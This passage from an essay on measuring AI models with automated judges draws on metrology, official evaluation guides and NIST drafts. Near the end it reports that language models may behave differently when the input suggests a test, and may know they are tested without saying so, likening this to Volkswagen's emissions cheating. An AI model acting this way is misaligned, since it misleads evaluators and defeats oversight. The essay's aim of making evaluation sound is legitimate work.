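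The Network's guide goes into more detail on judges. Its members are government bodies from nine countries, including the United States, Britain, Japan and Singapore, and from the European Union. It was their first joint guide to good practice, and the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) announced its completion in July, at the time of a meeting in Seoul. Singapore's AI Safety Institute also publishes it. It has these recommendations for evaluators who use a judge:

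- decide explicitly whether to automate the grading at all, since automation favours whatever a machine can score easily
- validate the judge against human judgements on a representative sample
- check the judge's bias and calibration
- consider several judges or rubrics, measure their agreement, and consider prediction-powered inference
- use the same scoring criteria, rubrics and graders for all candidates

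An evaluator who followed this advice would have most of the statement for the billing assistant. But the guide sets no minimum for the human sample and doesn't require the sample to come from the candidate under test. It has no entry for how the judge and candidate are related or how the judge was used in development, and it doesn't specify when a validation expires. Keeping the same grader is sound advice as long as that grader exists, but the guide has no procedure for replacing it.

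The guide also recommends using 70% to 80% of the test items to tune the prompts and settings, and keeping the rest for the final result. Evaluators could apply the same rule to the judge by calibrating it only on answers they did not use to tune its prompt.

Some researchers ask for more than the official guides do. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026) surveys work on making web pages more likely to appear in AI-written answers, where one model may rewrite the page, answer the question and score the result. It recommends choosing a judge from a different model family than the generator, hiding from the judge which version it is grading, and reporting sensitivity and specificity rather than only a correlation. It also recommends keeping one measure that needs no judge, such as clicks. Norman and colleagues propose a minimum protocol for validating a judge that corrects its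 agreement for chance, tests it on at least two benchmarks with different kinds of labels, and measures consistency together with bias. This is a good way to shortlist judges, but it describes the judge in general and cannot supply the error rates for a particular candidate.

NIST has meanwhile turned to other kinds of evaluation. In August it published a draft framework for organisations that want to design their own tests, described in ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026). In November it published a draft on measuring uplift, the improvement in what people can do with AI's help. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invites comments until 22 February.

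### Objections to the analogy

A sceptic could accept all these practices and still think that metrology is the wrong model for them, because people disagree about what makes an answer helpful in a way they don't about what mass is. A chain of calibrations only ties the result to one stated definition, such as what billing specialists would accept under version 2 of the guidelines, and leaves that disagreement unresolved. Two companies with different guidelines would then have traceable scores that nobody should compare, but readers could at least see why.

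Metrologists also have ways to report a property when the evidence is unclear. When NIST prepared a reference material from the ginkgo tree, it identified the species from DNA and rated its confidence on a four-level scale from "ambiguous" to "most confident". NIST certifies an identity only at the highest level. A panel could similarly mark the answers on which its members remain divided, and the evaluator could report the share of those answers separately. If a third of the answers were marked this way, the evaluator would need to define the measurand better before examining the judge.

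A second objection is that AI evaluation has no unit. A pass rate hardly needs one, since it is a share of answers, but a mark out of ten seems to have no fixed reference. Metrology has similar scales, such as Rockwell hardness, which depends on how deeply a hard point sinks into a material under a set load. Possolo and colleagues treat it as an ordinal property and say that the reference for some quantities may be a standard defined by a "conventionally stated method". Another solution comes from isotope chemistry, where the International Committee for Weights and Measures decided in 2015 that results that cannot yet be traced to the SI should be traced to agreed materials.

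If a convention is enough, as this reply claims, researchers could declare one version of GPT-4, with one prompt, to be the reference. Vicuna's 6.39 would then be correct by definition, but it would show only how GPT-4 rates Vicuna. The provider could also withdraw the reference at any time, and every developer would have a fixed target to optimise against. A hardness scale is useful because engineers have learned what its numbers mean for real parts. Researchers would similarly have to connect the judge's marks to something people care about, which requires human labels or user outcomes.

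Perrier (2025), in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, outlines a more systematic answer, a formal theory that would separate what evaluators observe directly from what they infer, make results from different evaluations comparable, and connect them to the methods engineers use to analyse risk. Perrier also emphasises that what counts as a capability depends partly on the chosen scales and procedures, which agrees well with the practice of conventional scales. The proposal is a research programme, however, and does not yet give evaluators a scale to use.

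The hardest objection to answer is that a candidate can adapt to the instrument that measures it, unlike a bag of rice on a scale. Manufacturers sometimes adapt their products to tests in this way. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that software in its diesel cars recognised emissions tests and reduced pollution only while they lasted. The instruments measured those emissions accurately, but the results did not represent normal driving. The Network's guide warns of a similar problem with language models, whose behaviour may change when something in the input suggests a test, and notes that a model can be aware of being tested without mentioning it.

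Regulators responded to the emissions problem by also measuring cars on public roads. The billing company could similarly draw a random sample of real conversations and check a month later whether those customers' bills were right. It would still need new labels for each version of the assistant, whereas a shopkeeper can use one calibrated scale for rice, flour and sugar. This makes traceability more expensive for AI than for groceries, especially for developers who want to publish many scores.
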